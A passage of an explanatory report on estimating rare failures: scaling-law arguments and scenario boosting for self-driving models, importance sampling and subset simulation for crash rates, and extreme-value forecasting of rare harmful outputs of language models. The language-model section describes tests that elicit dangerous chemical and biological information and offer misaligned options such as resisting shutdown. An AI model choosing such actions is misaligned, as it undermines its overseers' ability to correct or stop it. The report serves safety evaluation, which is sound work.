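The noise comes entirely from the ambiguous labels. If each common example had one correct label, the network could learn them all, and its corrections would shrink towards zero. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a related case in which networks learned to classify artificial data built from Zipf-distributed features. After a long initial phase, the error fell at the faster rate, which corresponds to T^(−0.2) here. When the networks instead predicted the next symbol in a sequence, the Zipf distribution did not change the final rate. A heavy tail therefore doesn't slow every kind of learning in the way the Mobileye argument assumes.

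Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by giving the model the intended direction of travel. The NVIDIA model receives a command, because the picture alone doesn't show whether the driver is about to turn, and Waymo's planner receives a route. Some ambiguity remains, such as whether to brake early or late.

The argument also assumes that common examples keep disturbing the parts of the network that handle rare ones. But in the solution Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units that recognise rare situations are switched off whenever a common example appears, and units of this type receive no correction while they are off. Most of the noise would therefore stop reaching them once training had brought the network close to that solution. They describe the result as rigorously proved in their companion post, but the published appendix only estimates the sizes of the signal and the noise,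 without following the whole network through training.

The most questionable assumption for driving is that a network has to learn each rare situation separately. In the artificial problem, the labels of the rare situations are arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. On the road, a network that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist will probably do better with a fallen motorcyclist too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suspect that real networks are slower than their simple one because noise builds up across many layers. That is possible, but those layers also allow a network to recognise what different situations have in common.

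The exponent of 0.1 follows from choosing β = 1.25, but neither post measures β for driving. With β = 1.5, the exponent would be 0.17, and cutting the error to a tenth would take a million times as much data instead of 10 billion times. NVIDIA's measured exponent of about 0.4 does not show which value is right either, because it describes an average dominated by lane keeping.

### The Chinchilla exponents

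Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite evidence from language models. They write that under the "Chinchilla law", error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. They point out that at α = 0.1, cutting an error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which does not support that figure. Its formula for the loss L of a language model is

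L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and E is a floor set by the unpredictability of text. The published fit has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, both about three times the claimed maximum. They apply only to the loss above the floor. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the data-dependent part of the loss a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data. That is still impractical, but it is far less than 10²⁰.

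Fitting without a floor may be one reason some exponents are close to 0.1. NVIDIA's fit without a floor had an exponent of −0.127, while its fit with a floor, which used one additional dataset, had an exponent of −0.33.

A fit of this kind cannot support an extrapolation of 20 orders of magnitude. According to a replication study, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the original training sets ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, a factor of 100. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the models used to fit it. A language model's loss also measures how well it predicts text, not how often it fails, and much of that loss remains however good the model becomes. The case for very slow learning of rare driving situations therefore has to rest on the derivation and its assumptions.

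### Scenario boosting

The remedy that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose in *Driving The Long Tail* is to stop waiting for rare situations to turn up and to concentrate training on the ones where the model fails. They call it scenario boosting, after boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Ordinary boosting works badly with noisy data, because a mislabelled image remains "wrong" and keeps gaining weight. It also cannot go beyond the examples in the training set. Scenario boosting applies the weight to a whole type of situation instead:

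minimise over θ: max over s of (average loss on variations of scenario s),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. This is the same kind of objective as group DRO's, which minimises the loss of the worst group, except that nobody has to list the groups in advance. A software agent called Meteor, built around a model that handles both images and text, proposes them during training.

1. **Name the failure.** Meteor examines the driving model's errors on the training data and suggests a cause. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person, so it overlooks people who are partly hidden.
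2. **Find variations.** Meteor turns the suggestion into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It runs them on an archive that Mobileye says holds millions of hours of driving. When the archive has too few examples, a generative model produces artificial video.
3. **Confirm that the failure repeats.** The driving model processes the new examples. If its loss on them is significantly worse than its average loss, Meteor accepts the scenario. Otherwise it treats the original error as a one-off.
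4. **Retrain.** The confirmed examples go into the training data, and the process starts again with the updated model.

The derivation shows why this could be effective. The earlier situation, with a probability of one in a million and d = 1,000, needed about a billion steps. If developers raise its share of the training examples to 1%, the noise limit falls to 10 steps and the limit for seeing it once falls to 100. These figures are lower bounds for an artificial network, not forecasts for a car, but the benefit of concentrating the data does not depend on the exact numbers. An event that happens once in 10,000 hours should appear about 100 times in a million hours of recordings, and a good search engine could collect most of them.

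However, the method starts from errors on data that the company already has, so it cannot discover a failure in a situation that nobody has recorded. Step 3 can also go wrong if a real danger is so unusual that the archive holds nothing similar, or if Meteor describes it badly. The search would then return ordinary scenes that the model handles well, and Meteor would treat the failure as a one-off. Generating video helps only if the model fails on artificial scenes for the same reasons as on real ones.

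Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". A falling rate of new scenarios as Meteor examines more driving would be evidence that the discovery of failures converges in this way. The post doesn't report that rate, or how often the driving model failed on any scenario before and after retraining. It gives examples of scenarios that Meteor has found, including an aeroplane on a road and passengers spilling out of a bus. Mobileye is describing its own product, and it explains how the method should work but gives no measurements of the benefit.

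### Measurements of targeted and synthetic data

Other teams provide some evidence that the choice of data matters. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which also found different open-loop and closed-loop patterns, used about 30,000 hours of driving from 23 types of scenario. It concludes that the mix of scenarios plays a key role in how performance improves with data. According to Jeon and colleagues, it found that adding rare scenarios works better than adding randomly chosen ones, and Baniodeh and colleagues describe the gains from a larger share of rare scenarios as significant. This supports the general idea behind scenario boosting, but people chose the scenario types in that study, so it does not test whether an agent such as Meteor can find the right ones.

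*OpenLongTail* (2026) presents a system that converts ordinary driving videos from many sources into synthetic multi-camera recordings for training driving models. The paper reports better closed-loop driving in rare scenarios after training on the converted videos, and planned paths that better suited the scene around unusual vehicles, cyclists and complex junctions. The source of the data made a difference, as an NVIDIA dataset had many more of the complex junctions the team wanted than a Waymo dataset, which had few or none. Like Mobileye, the team evaluated its own system, but it did at least compare models trained with and without the additional data.

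Improvement across a set of rare scenarios does not show that any particular failure has been fixed, and retraining on a known failure can leave it in place, as in one of Waymo's recalls. The model may also memorise the retrieved examples without learning what they have in common, as the Waterbirds networks did with 56 pictures. Developers can check for this by testing the model on real recordings of the scenario that were kept out of training. By the rule of three, about 300 independent recordings without a failure would put the failure rate for that scenario below 1% with 95% confidence. For an event that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 recordings takes about three million hours.

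## Simulating rare crashes to estimate how often they happen

Engineers can create a rare situation in a simulator as often as they like. But these runs overrepresent dangerous situations, so the share that end in a crash is not the crash rate in ordinary driving. Engineers have long faced the same problem with other reliable systems, such as spacecraft computers. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes two main solutions. Importance sampling weights the results to correct for the extra danger, and subset simulation approaches the rare event in stages.

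### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic, and let Q(x) be its probability in the simulator, where testers have made dangerous situations more common. Each simulated run gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the number of all runs N:

crash rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the runs i that ended in a crash.

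Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million. Direct sampling, which simulates traffic as it naturally occurs, needs about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. A tester who puts a cut-in into half of the runs needs only 20,000. About 10,000 of them then contain a cut-in, and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

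100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001.

The relative standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 crashes from direct sampling, with one five-thousandth of the runs.

The ideal Q would produce only crashes, with different crashes in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. But constructing this Q requires already knowing the crash rate, so practical methods search for a Q close to it.

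### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let f be the shortest time to collision during a run, and let L₁ > L₂ > … > Lₘ be a series of thresholds, the last of which counts as a failure. Then

P(failure) = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ Lₘ | f ≤ Lₘ₋₁).

The tester simulates 1,000 ordinary runs, sets L₁ so that 100 of them fall below it, and discards the rest. The tester then makes slightly altered copies of the remaining 100. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps the copies below L₁ and in the proportions in which such runs naturally occur. Once there are 1,000 runs again, the tester sets L₂ to keep the 100 most dangerous and repeats the process. If six levels each keep a tenth of the runs, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs.

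If all the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be √(6 × 0.9/100), or 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that precision. The real error is larger because the altered copies resemble their originals. Liu and Feng add that the thresholds and the method for making new runs are hard to design for complex problems.

### Six vehicles on a Californian motorway

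In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including the networks that process its sensor data. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 kilometres of the I-80 motorway, one of them driven by the system under test. To control the other five, they trained several networks to imitate drivers in public traffic recordings and used the differences between the networks to define a distribution of driving styles. The driving styles and the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds were described by about 500 numbers, which could vary from run to run.

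They searched for a good Q by the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps.

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current Q, which starts out equal to P.
2. Pick the most dangerous 1%, judged by the shortest time to collision.
3. Weight these runs by P/Q and shift Q towards them.

A fresh sample from the best Q then gives the final estimate. The team estimated how often a lidar-based driver's time to collision would fall to 0.14 seconds or less, and the table gives the results per million runs.

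| Method | Runs | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Direct sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

Importance sampling was more precise than direct sampling with the same number of final runs. But the search for Q took another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 direct runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5. The method was more worthwhile for a camera-based driver, whose simulations were about 15 times slower. The search for that driver's Q took 20,000 runs, and the resulting Q produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling.

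Under the learned Q, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The search also produced many sideswipes, because the team measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for collisions at the side. The choice of danger score therefore affects which crashes the search finds.

### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard thresholds of subset simulation with gradual ones. At each level, the method multiplies the natural probability of a run by e^(−b(f − L)) if its safety score f is above the failure threshold L, and by 1 if the run is a failure. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary traffic, and increasing b gives safe runs less weight.

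The method again calculates the failure probability as a product of ratios between neighbouring levels, with a final correction for the safe runs that remain. It estimates each ratio from samples at both levels. This works best when the two sets of samples overlap, so a neural network transforms the samples to increase the overlap. The method also uses the slope of the safety score to steer new samples towards failures.

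The team repeated each test ten times, using the same number of simulations for every method. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) relative error. Level splitting is closely related to subset simulation.

| Task | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Level splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
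| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the racing programs, the errors include only the variation between repetitions. Level splitting did worse than direct sampling on the hill, where the failures occupy a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore with altered copies. Other researchers had formally proved that the hill car's controller works when the car starts at rest. Failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover.

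The two racing programs show how an average can hide tail error. AttentionAgentRacer had a slightly higher average score than the other program, 903 against 899, but failed about 2.6 times as often.

### The curse of rarity

A sampler that learns from crashes has few examples to learn from when the car under test rarely crashes. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are so rare, and driving situations involve so many variables, that most data contain very little information about these events. They become even rarer as the car gets safer.

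Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, which is the average of the corrections computed from the training examples. Suppose that only a share s of the examples is safety-critical and that the corrections from the others average out to zero. Those other examples then add only noise, much as common examples do in the Mobileye argument. Liu and Feng prove that leaving them out keeps the expected gradient the same and cuts its variance by a factor of at least 1/s, if corrections from critical and ordinary examples are about equally large. With s at one in a million, the variance falls at least a millionfold. The variance grows in proportion to 1/s. Liu and Feng say it grows "exponentially" with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

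*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to train the traffic around a simulated car. Most of the time, the other vehicles behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network learns only from moments that a separate measure flags as critical because a crash could follow within about a second. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps from training. The reward penalises crashes with large weights, because large weights increase the variance of the estimated crash rate.

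In 234 million direct runs of 400 metres each, the car crashed about 37 times, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. In 3.15 million runs with the trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times. The weighted crash rate from these runs agreed with the direct rate within the precision of the test.

The team considered an estimate precise enough when its 90% interval extended no more than 30% either side of it. Direct sampling needed 190 million runs to reach that precision, while the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout.

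Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, adding virtual vehicles around it through its sensor data. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million direct runs at each. Samples this small can miss rare kinds of crash. For example, a kind that the trained traffic provokes once in 1,000 runs has only a 14% chance of appearing in 156.

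### Finding crashes without measuring their rate

Testers who only want examples of crashes to fix don't need the weights. Most research on testing end-to-end driving systems seems to have this aim. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies, 16 of which generate critical scenarios. Judging by the review's summaries, only one of the 17 estimates a failure probability.

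Warner, Eddy and colleagues tried two search methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, and say they were the first to do so (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, July 2026). In their simulations, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors disturb the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

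Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose these errors at each moment. The agent receives a higher reward for more probable errors. It receives a penalty if the run ends without a collision, and the penalty is larger the farther the truck stayed from the other vehicle. Diffusion-based failure sampling instead trains a generative model on whole sequences of errors. It keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats.

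| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

As with Hüger's selected frames, neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is an operational failure rate. Despite its title, the study computes no weighted estimate. The direct runs are more informative, since 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate below 0.15% by the rule of three, in this scenario and under the assumed errors.

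The collisions from stress testing also required far less probable errors. A gap of nearly 1,400 in log-probability is so large that, with proper weights, these collisions would probably add next to nothing to the crash rate. (The comparison is rough, since collisions end runs at different times.)

Stress testing kept finding variations of one pattern, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse, while diffusion-based sampling found more varied collisions. An automated search can therefore stop finding new failures because it has stopped exploring, so convergence is weak evidence that it has found them all.

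Both methods are still useful for debugging. The team grouped the collisions from stress testing by their error sequences and found three clusters. When they replayed a typical sequence from each cluster, the truck collided in every scenario they tried.

### When has an estimate converged?

With importance sampling, the number of crashes alone no longer determines the precision, because one crash with a large weight can outweigh hundreds of others. The effective number of crashes is

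n = (Σw)² / Σw²,

with both sums over the runs that ended in a crash. If all the weights are equal, n is simply the number of crashes. The relative error is about 1/√n. (The usual effective sample size applies the same formula to all runs, but a crash rate depends on the weights of the crashes.)

The results from Feng and colleagues show how much uneven weights can reduce precision. Their precision target requires about 30 crashes under direct sampling. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, so 91,000 runs contained about 290 crashes. Roughly ten simulated crashes therefore gave as much precision as one crash from direct sampling.

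The variance and the effective number of crashes can't account for a kind of crash that never appeared. Suppose the car in the cut-in example also crashes whenever a lorry ahead sheds its load, which happens on one trip in 200,000. The true crash rate is now six per million trips. The tester, who doesn't know about this weakness, again simulates 20,000 runs, half of them without a cut-in.

The chance that a shed load appears in at least one of those 10,000 runs is about 5%. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate is still about one per million, with 100 effective crashes and a relative standard error of 10%, so it seems to have converged even though it is about a sixth of the true rate.

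If a shed load does appear, that one crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 per million. The effective number of crashes drops from 100 to 1.02, so the check reveals the problem only after the test has found the missing kind of crash. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates average six per million over many repetitions. It would be biased if the tester had put a cut-in into every run. As Feng and colleagues explain, unbiasedness requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever ordinary traffic could lead to a crash.

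Repeating the whole test helps, but there is a 61% chance that ten repetitions would all miss the shed load. Subset simulation has a similar weakness, because the runs kept by its first level would be near misses with other vehicles, and small changes to those runs would rarely add a shed load.

Feng and colleagues got a misleading result of this kind. In one version of their method, the network learned from the same traffic it was controlling. This traffic caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but comparison with the direct runs showed that the weighted crash rate was too low.

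The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain another case. For the lidar-based driver and a threshold of 0.19 seconds, 1.3 million direct runs gave an estimate of 1,330 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 32. Importance sampling gave 1,080, with a standard error of 95. For the camera-based driver at 0.24 seconds, direct runs gave 432 per million, with a standard error of 90, and importance sampling gave 190, with a standard error of 31.

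Both gaps are about 2.5 standard errors, and importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of eight comparisons. Chance may explain some of this, since results at neighbouring thresholds come from the same runs. But importance sampling would also give lower estimates if Q seldom produced certain kinds of dangerous run. Comparing the two methods on milder events, which direct sampling can still measure, is therefore a useful check, although agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement on crashes.

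### A guarantee for a limited number of runs

Standard errors are reliable only when a test has recorded enough failures of every important kind. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that holds for any number of runs. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution that concentrates on suspected failures and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

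p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results, with each failure-free run counted as zero.

In the cut-in example, W is about 2 and N is 20,000. The 95% bound is then about 0.00086, or one in 1,160, although the estimate is one in a million. The bound covers the true rate of six per million, which includes the shed loads that the test missed.

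Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which a better choice of suspected failures cannot reduce. At 95% confidence, this term is at least 8.6/N, so certifying a rate below one in a million would take at least 8.6 million runs. Under the rule of three, direct simulation would take three million runs, provided none of them failed.

The bound is more useful for common failures. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 1.38%, while the standard bound from direct sampling was 1.43%. Their other test, an adaptive cruise control system, had a failure rate of 0.845%. Both failure rates are far higher than those safety engineers need to certify, so the result makes importance sampling more rigorous but doesn't make very small failure rates easier to prove.

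### Too many variables

The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each time step at which the tester changed the traffic, so weights become very uneven across runs as more steps are changed. If each changed step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.1, the mean squared weight after 100 changed steps is about 13,800, and that many runs provide roughly as much information as one unweighted run. Liu and Feng (2022) write that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier importance-sampling tests of driving systems covered only simple scenarios.

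Feng and colleagues address this by changing only a few steps. In this example, changing five steps instead of 100 would reduce the mean squared weight to 1.6. They report a gain of about 940 times even for trips of 25 kilometres, which is smaller than for shorter trips, partly because crashes are less rare on a longer trip. O'Kelly and colleagues instead limit how far Q can move from P by allowing the average of each network parameter to shift by at most 0.01. This keeps the weights manageable but also restricts the kinds of driving that the search can reach.

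Song and colleagues presented the 17 studies to 21 practitioners at a large car company. The practitioners said that they already use techniques similar to subset simulation, and that the large number of variables is still a key limitation.

### Wrong assumptions about traffic

Even a perfectly converged estimate describes only the simulator. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their method has the same expected result as their own simulation of ordinary traffic. They vary the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather.

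An error in P carries over directly to the crash rate. If cut-ins happen on three trips in 10,000 instead of one, the crash rate in the original example is three per million, and more runs with the old P would never reveal this. The tester can still check how much the assumption matters by recalculating the weights with a different P, which requires no new simulations. Sinha and colleagues, who take P as known, warn that a gap between P and reality could lead to overconfidence. They suggest calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible distributions and monitoring deployed systems for unfamiliar conditions.

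O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their method still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when P is wrong. This is a good reason to use the method to search for such scenarios, but it doesn't make the estimated crash rate accurate.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) object in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many critical tests create situations no vehicle could handle and then count the crashes as the vehicle's failures. In four of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found for the truck, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Weights partly answer this objection, because each unavoidable crash then counts only in proportion to its probability.

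Li and colleagues also tested eight open-source autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a hard test did not imply passing easier ones. This weakens an argument in the trucking study, where Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors rather than measuring those of real sensors. They treated the assumed errors as an upper limit and argued that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But a planner could handle a large error well and a smaller one badly. The team had also not yet explored how well the simulated collisions match real ones.

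The practitioners in the industry review had similar doubts about which variables the studies include and whether the generated scenarios are realistic. Five of them rated the importance of 12 open questions, and how to validate a simulator's credibility ranked third, with 4.2 out of 5. Many of the company's test scenarios replay recorded drives, which its current tools cannot freely alter.

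## Forecasting the rarest outputs of language models

Testers of a driving system can simulate dangerous traffic because they have a statistical model of ordinary traffic, but developers of a language model have no such description of what users will type. They usually test it on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users of a popular model send billions a day.

Models answer far more queries in deployment than in testing, so a test with no failures provides almost no evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion queries. If the true rate is one in ten million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the problem, but a billion queries will produce about 100 failures.

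### Extreme value theory

One way to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in a test is to extrapolate from the test's worst results. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides the formulas. Its classic use is to estimate the chance of a flood or rainstorm bigger than any on record.

Take the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. As n grows, the suitably rescaled maximum can settle into only one family of distributions:

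P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. A related result covers all values above a high threshold u, not just the largest. The amount by which they exceed it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(X > u + x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

with the same ξ but usually a different σ. When ξ is 0, this becomes e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, in which very large values are more common. A negative ξ means that no value can exceed u − σ/ξ.

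A forecast far beyond the data depends heavily on ξ. In an invented example, 1% of a model's errors exceed a threshold of 10, and σ is 2.

| Shape ξ | Chance of an error above 15 | Chance of an error above 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 8.2 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 13 in 10,000 | 410 in 10 million |

With 100 errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1 when ξ is near zero. A tester who estimated ξ as 0 could therefore barely rule out either of the other two rows.

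The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary values that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves too few values to fit. A common method is to fit the distribution at a range of thresholds, plot ξ against the threshold and choose the lowest threshold in the region where ξ stays roughly constant.

### The largest errors of ordinary predictors

Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, applied the theory to models that predict a number. They split a dataset at random many times, each time training a model on one part and recording its largest error on the other. They then fitted the distribution of maxima to these errors.

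In one test, a linear model predicted life expectancy from 1,853 records of national health data. Its average error was 2.8 years, but Michelucci and Venturini report that its largest error would stay below 25.6 years 95% of the time. They call the average "overly optimistic", but the two figures measure different things, and the largest of many errors is bound to exceed the average.

The figure of 25.6 also conflicts with the paper's fit. It gives ξ = −0.296, μ = 18.2 and σ = 1.56, which would make any error above 23.5 years impossible. Reversing the sign of ξ gives exactly 25.6. Some statistical software defines ξ with the opposite sign, which may explain the discrepancy. If so, the fitted errors have no upper limit, whereas the paper describes negative values of ξ as indicating that errors are bounded.

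Repeated splitting can also make the fit look more certain than it is. Another of their datasets has only 442 diabetes patients, so the same few badly predicted patients produce the largest error in many of the splits. The 95% interval for ξ, from −0.330 to −0.320, is very narrow because the data were split many times, so it is little guide to how large an error on a new patient could be.

Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that the theory assumes a distribution that doesn't change over time, and that small datasets make its estimates less reliable.

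### Measuring how close each query came to a failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, measures the elicitation probability of each query, which is the probability p that the model shows a harmful behaviour when it answers that query. Each output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but p can be extrapolated even when a test has no failures. Because a language model picks its words at random from probabilities it computes, a query that it nearly always refuses can still have a small positive p.

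If the behaviour is one particular sentence, the developer can calculate p directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the successive words. Otherwise the developer has to sample many answers to the same query and count how many show the behaviour. The forecast then takes three steps.

1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score higher) = a × score + b.
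3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line corresponds to ξ = 0 in the generalised Pareto distribution. Extreme value theory also allows other values of ξ, so the line is an additional assumption. Jones and colleagues support it partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how a language model's loss falls during training.

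Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries (the numbers here are invented). About ten have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and about one has a probability above 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, the line in this example is fitted to only those two points.

| Number of queries | Score | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
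| 10,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 0.32 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from 8 to 4 to 2 and so on. The developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer in the test, yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces such an answer about one in ten times it is sent.

The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the highest probability among the 1,000 queries had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.011.

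Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen level, and the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. A million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

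### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. A second group of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to adapt a model to a task. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown.

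The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
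| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above one half, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row, which supports fitting the extremes separately from the ordinary cases. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The paper also reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000, averaged the same way. Most of these were probably forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

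Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. For the highest elicitation probability on dangerous substances, the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the bell curve's 72%.

The main experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword indicating that information. In some cases, every query in the test had an elicitation probability below one half, but a query in the larger set exceeded it. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases, which are the ones a developer would most want to know about. The experiment required about a million answers, although the team suggests that developers could save effort by dropping queries that are clearly not among the worst.

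None of the forecasts extrapolated to more than about 1,000 times as many queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating to a million times as many. Jones and colleagues write that this needs only "slightly more extrapolation", which seems too optimistic. In an experiment on choosing between two models for writing test queries, they found that the forecasts tended to be too high, and that the error grew with the amount of extrapolation. A line that rises without limit implies that a large enough set of queries will always include one that produces the behaviour almost every time. If scores have a ceiling, the line will overshoot in this way.

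### Estimating a rare output from inside the model

Other researchers try to calculate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur or extrapolating from near misses. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains why this could be useful. Developers commonly have a team search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, then train the model not to respond to those inputs in that way. When such inputs are extremely rare, the team may find none, even though its process for generating inputs still has a small chance of producing one. The Center wants to estimate that chance.

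Its simplest proposal approximates the numbers inside the network with a multivariate bell curve. The method starts with the distribution of inputs and works out the best-fitting bell curve after each layer. The curve for the last layer gives a probability for the catastrophic output, even if no known input produces it.

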